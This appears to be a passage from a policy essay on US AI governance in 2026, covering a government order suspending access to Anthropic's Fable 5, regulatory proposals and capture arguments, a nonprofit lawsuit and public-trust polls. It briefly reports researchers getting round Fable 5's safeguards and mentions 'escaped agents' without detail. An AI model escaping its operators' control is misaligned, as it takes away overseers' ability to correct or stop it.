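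Amazon researchers reportedly found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the technique exposed only a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. An unnamed White House official described the order to suspend access as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models, and it restored access on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

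Outsiders cannot tell who was right. The order came in a letter that neither side published, as Hoefer (2026) points out in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*. One news report, based on a single source, suggested that officials feared a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic says the government never raised this. The Pentagon had also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, so it is possible that a grudge played a part.

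An elected president's administration made this decision, but very few people were satisfied with it. Besides an election, authority seems to need a known standard, stated reasons and a way to appeal, which Cambridge's ordinance had and the June order lacked. The Atlantic Council's analyst proposes requiring a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before any such order, notice to Congress within 48 hours, and expiry after 30 days unless new evidence justifies a renewal. These requirements would take little effort to meet, and none would have stopped the government from acting on 12 June if it had good evidence.

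The US government finished its voluntary framework in August and, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), declined to publish it. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered.

A published process can also be weak. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework that requires tests by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, but lets a developer release its model if the centre misses a deadline. An understaffed centre would then approve models by default, whereas without the deadline it could block them. When a legislature grants authority without staff, its choice about the deadline therefore mostly determines whether models are released.

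### Regulatory capture

On 30 November Amodei made a second, broader proposal, which would let the government block training as well as release, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed, and companies would stay liable for harm even if they obeyed every rule.

David Sacks called it "regulatory capture", arguing that audits and assessments are fixed costs that large companies can absorb and makers of small custom models can't. He had argued more broadly in September that Anthropic and OpenAI set the pace of the industry, so they can slow down without anyone's permission if their models frighten them (quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, 2026). He also thought the evaluators Anthropic wants to empower, such as METR, were too close to its investors and staff.

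Anthropic's June framework largely resolves the objection about small companies. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that it covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. It would not cover a start-up adapting a small model for law firms. The objection still has force among the companies it does cover. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be 4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.04% for one earning $50 billion.

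Raising the threshold for regulation protects competition but lets through dangerous models from smaller developers, so a legislature has to weigh competition against safety. It can't leave that choice to Anthropic, which has an interest in where the threshold is set.

Sacks's other worry is political. On a podcast after the midterm elections, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), he predicted that a federal AI department would refuse to approve models until companies suppressed what officials considered misinformation. Amodei's four dangers don't include speech, but officials can apply laws beyond their original purpose. The best recent example is the June order, in which the administration Sacks advises used export rules to take a product off the domestic market.

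His alternative has the same weakness as the builders' case in general. Two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, would be setting the world's limit on risk whether or not they privately agreed to slow down. He relies on customers and lawsuits to discipline them, but on Shavell's reasoning that works for everyday harms, not for catastrophes.

Others think Amodei's proposals are too weak. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), argue that nobody knows how to reliably tell whether a model will be dangerous, so case-by-case approval could let companies carry on as before with official endorsement. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superhuman AI permanently and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the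 Frontier Essay*, supports most of the principles but doubts that audits will have much effect, because a company can meet a risk-reporting requirement without being candid.

The term "regulatory capture" describes this outcome better than it describes the one Sacks fears. The airlines used the Civil Aeronautics Board to keep rivals out, but a regulator can also serve an industry by approving everything it does.

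### The November lawsuit

Rather than wait for legislators, four non-profits, including Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court on 12 November to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing more advanced models. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, a legal term for harm to the health or comfort of a whole community. Their main evidence is statements by the companies' own leaders. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* cites Amodei's 2025 estimate of a 25% chance that AI development turns out disastrously. In their complaint, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, the plaintiffs write that no industry has "the right to self-regulate the development of such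 dangerous products".

That is the argument from legitimacy in legal form, but a court is an awkward place to settle it. A judge would have to decide how much risk is too much using only the two sides' evidence, and an order would bind five companies but none of their foreign rivals. In 2009 a federal judge dismissed the Alaskan village of Kivalina's climate suit partly because she thought elected officials should decide who bears the cost of global warming. A state judge applying California law doesn't have to follow her, but may well be reluctant to decide for the same reason.

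In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company would work with states on rules, provided they covered the whole industry. Like Suffolk County's objections, the suit can have an effect without succeeding.

### Whom the public trusts

Americans want limits on AI but don't much trust the government or companies to set them. Eastland reported that more than seven in ten voters in a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll preferred candidates who backed stricter guardrails. But in a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 62% of American adults had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use it responsibly. AI experts were almost as sceptical, at 53% and 55%.

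The near tie gives neither side of the 2026 dispute a mandate. Across 25 countries that Pew surveyed in 2025, a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% in the United States. Gallup found in the same year that 72% of Americans wanted independent experts to test AI systems, far more than chose the government or the companies. All of these trust surveys predate the June order and the escaped agents, either of which could have changed people's minds.

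A poll also records what people think before they have studied a question. The residents on Cambridge's board had half a year to study theirs and could question witnesses. Belgium came closer to this in 2024, when it brought together 60 randomly chosen residents for three weekends to discuss AI in Europe. They wrote recommendations, but unlike the Cambridge board, they had no council to turn these into law.
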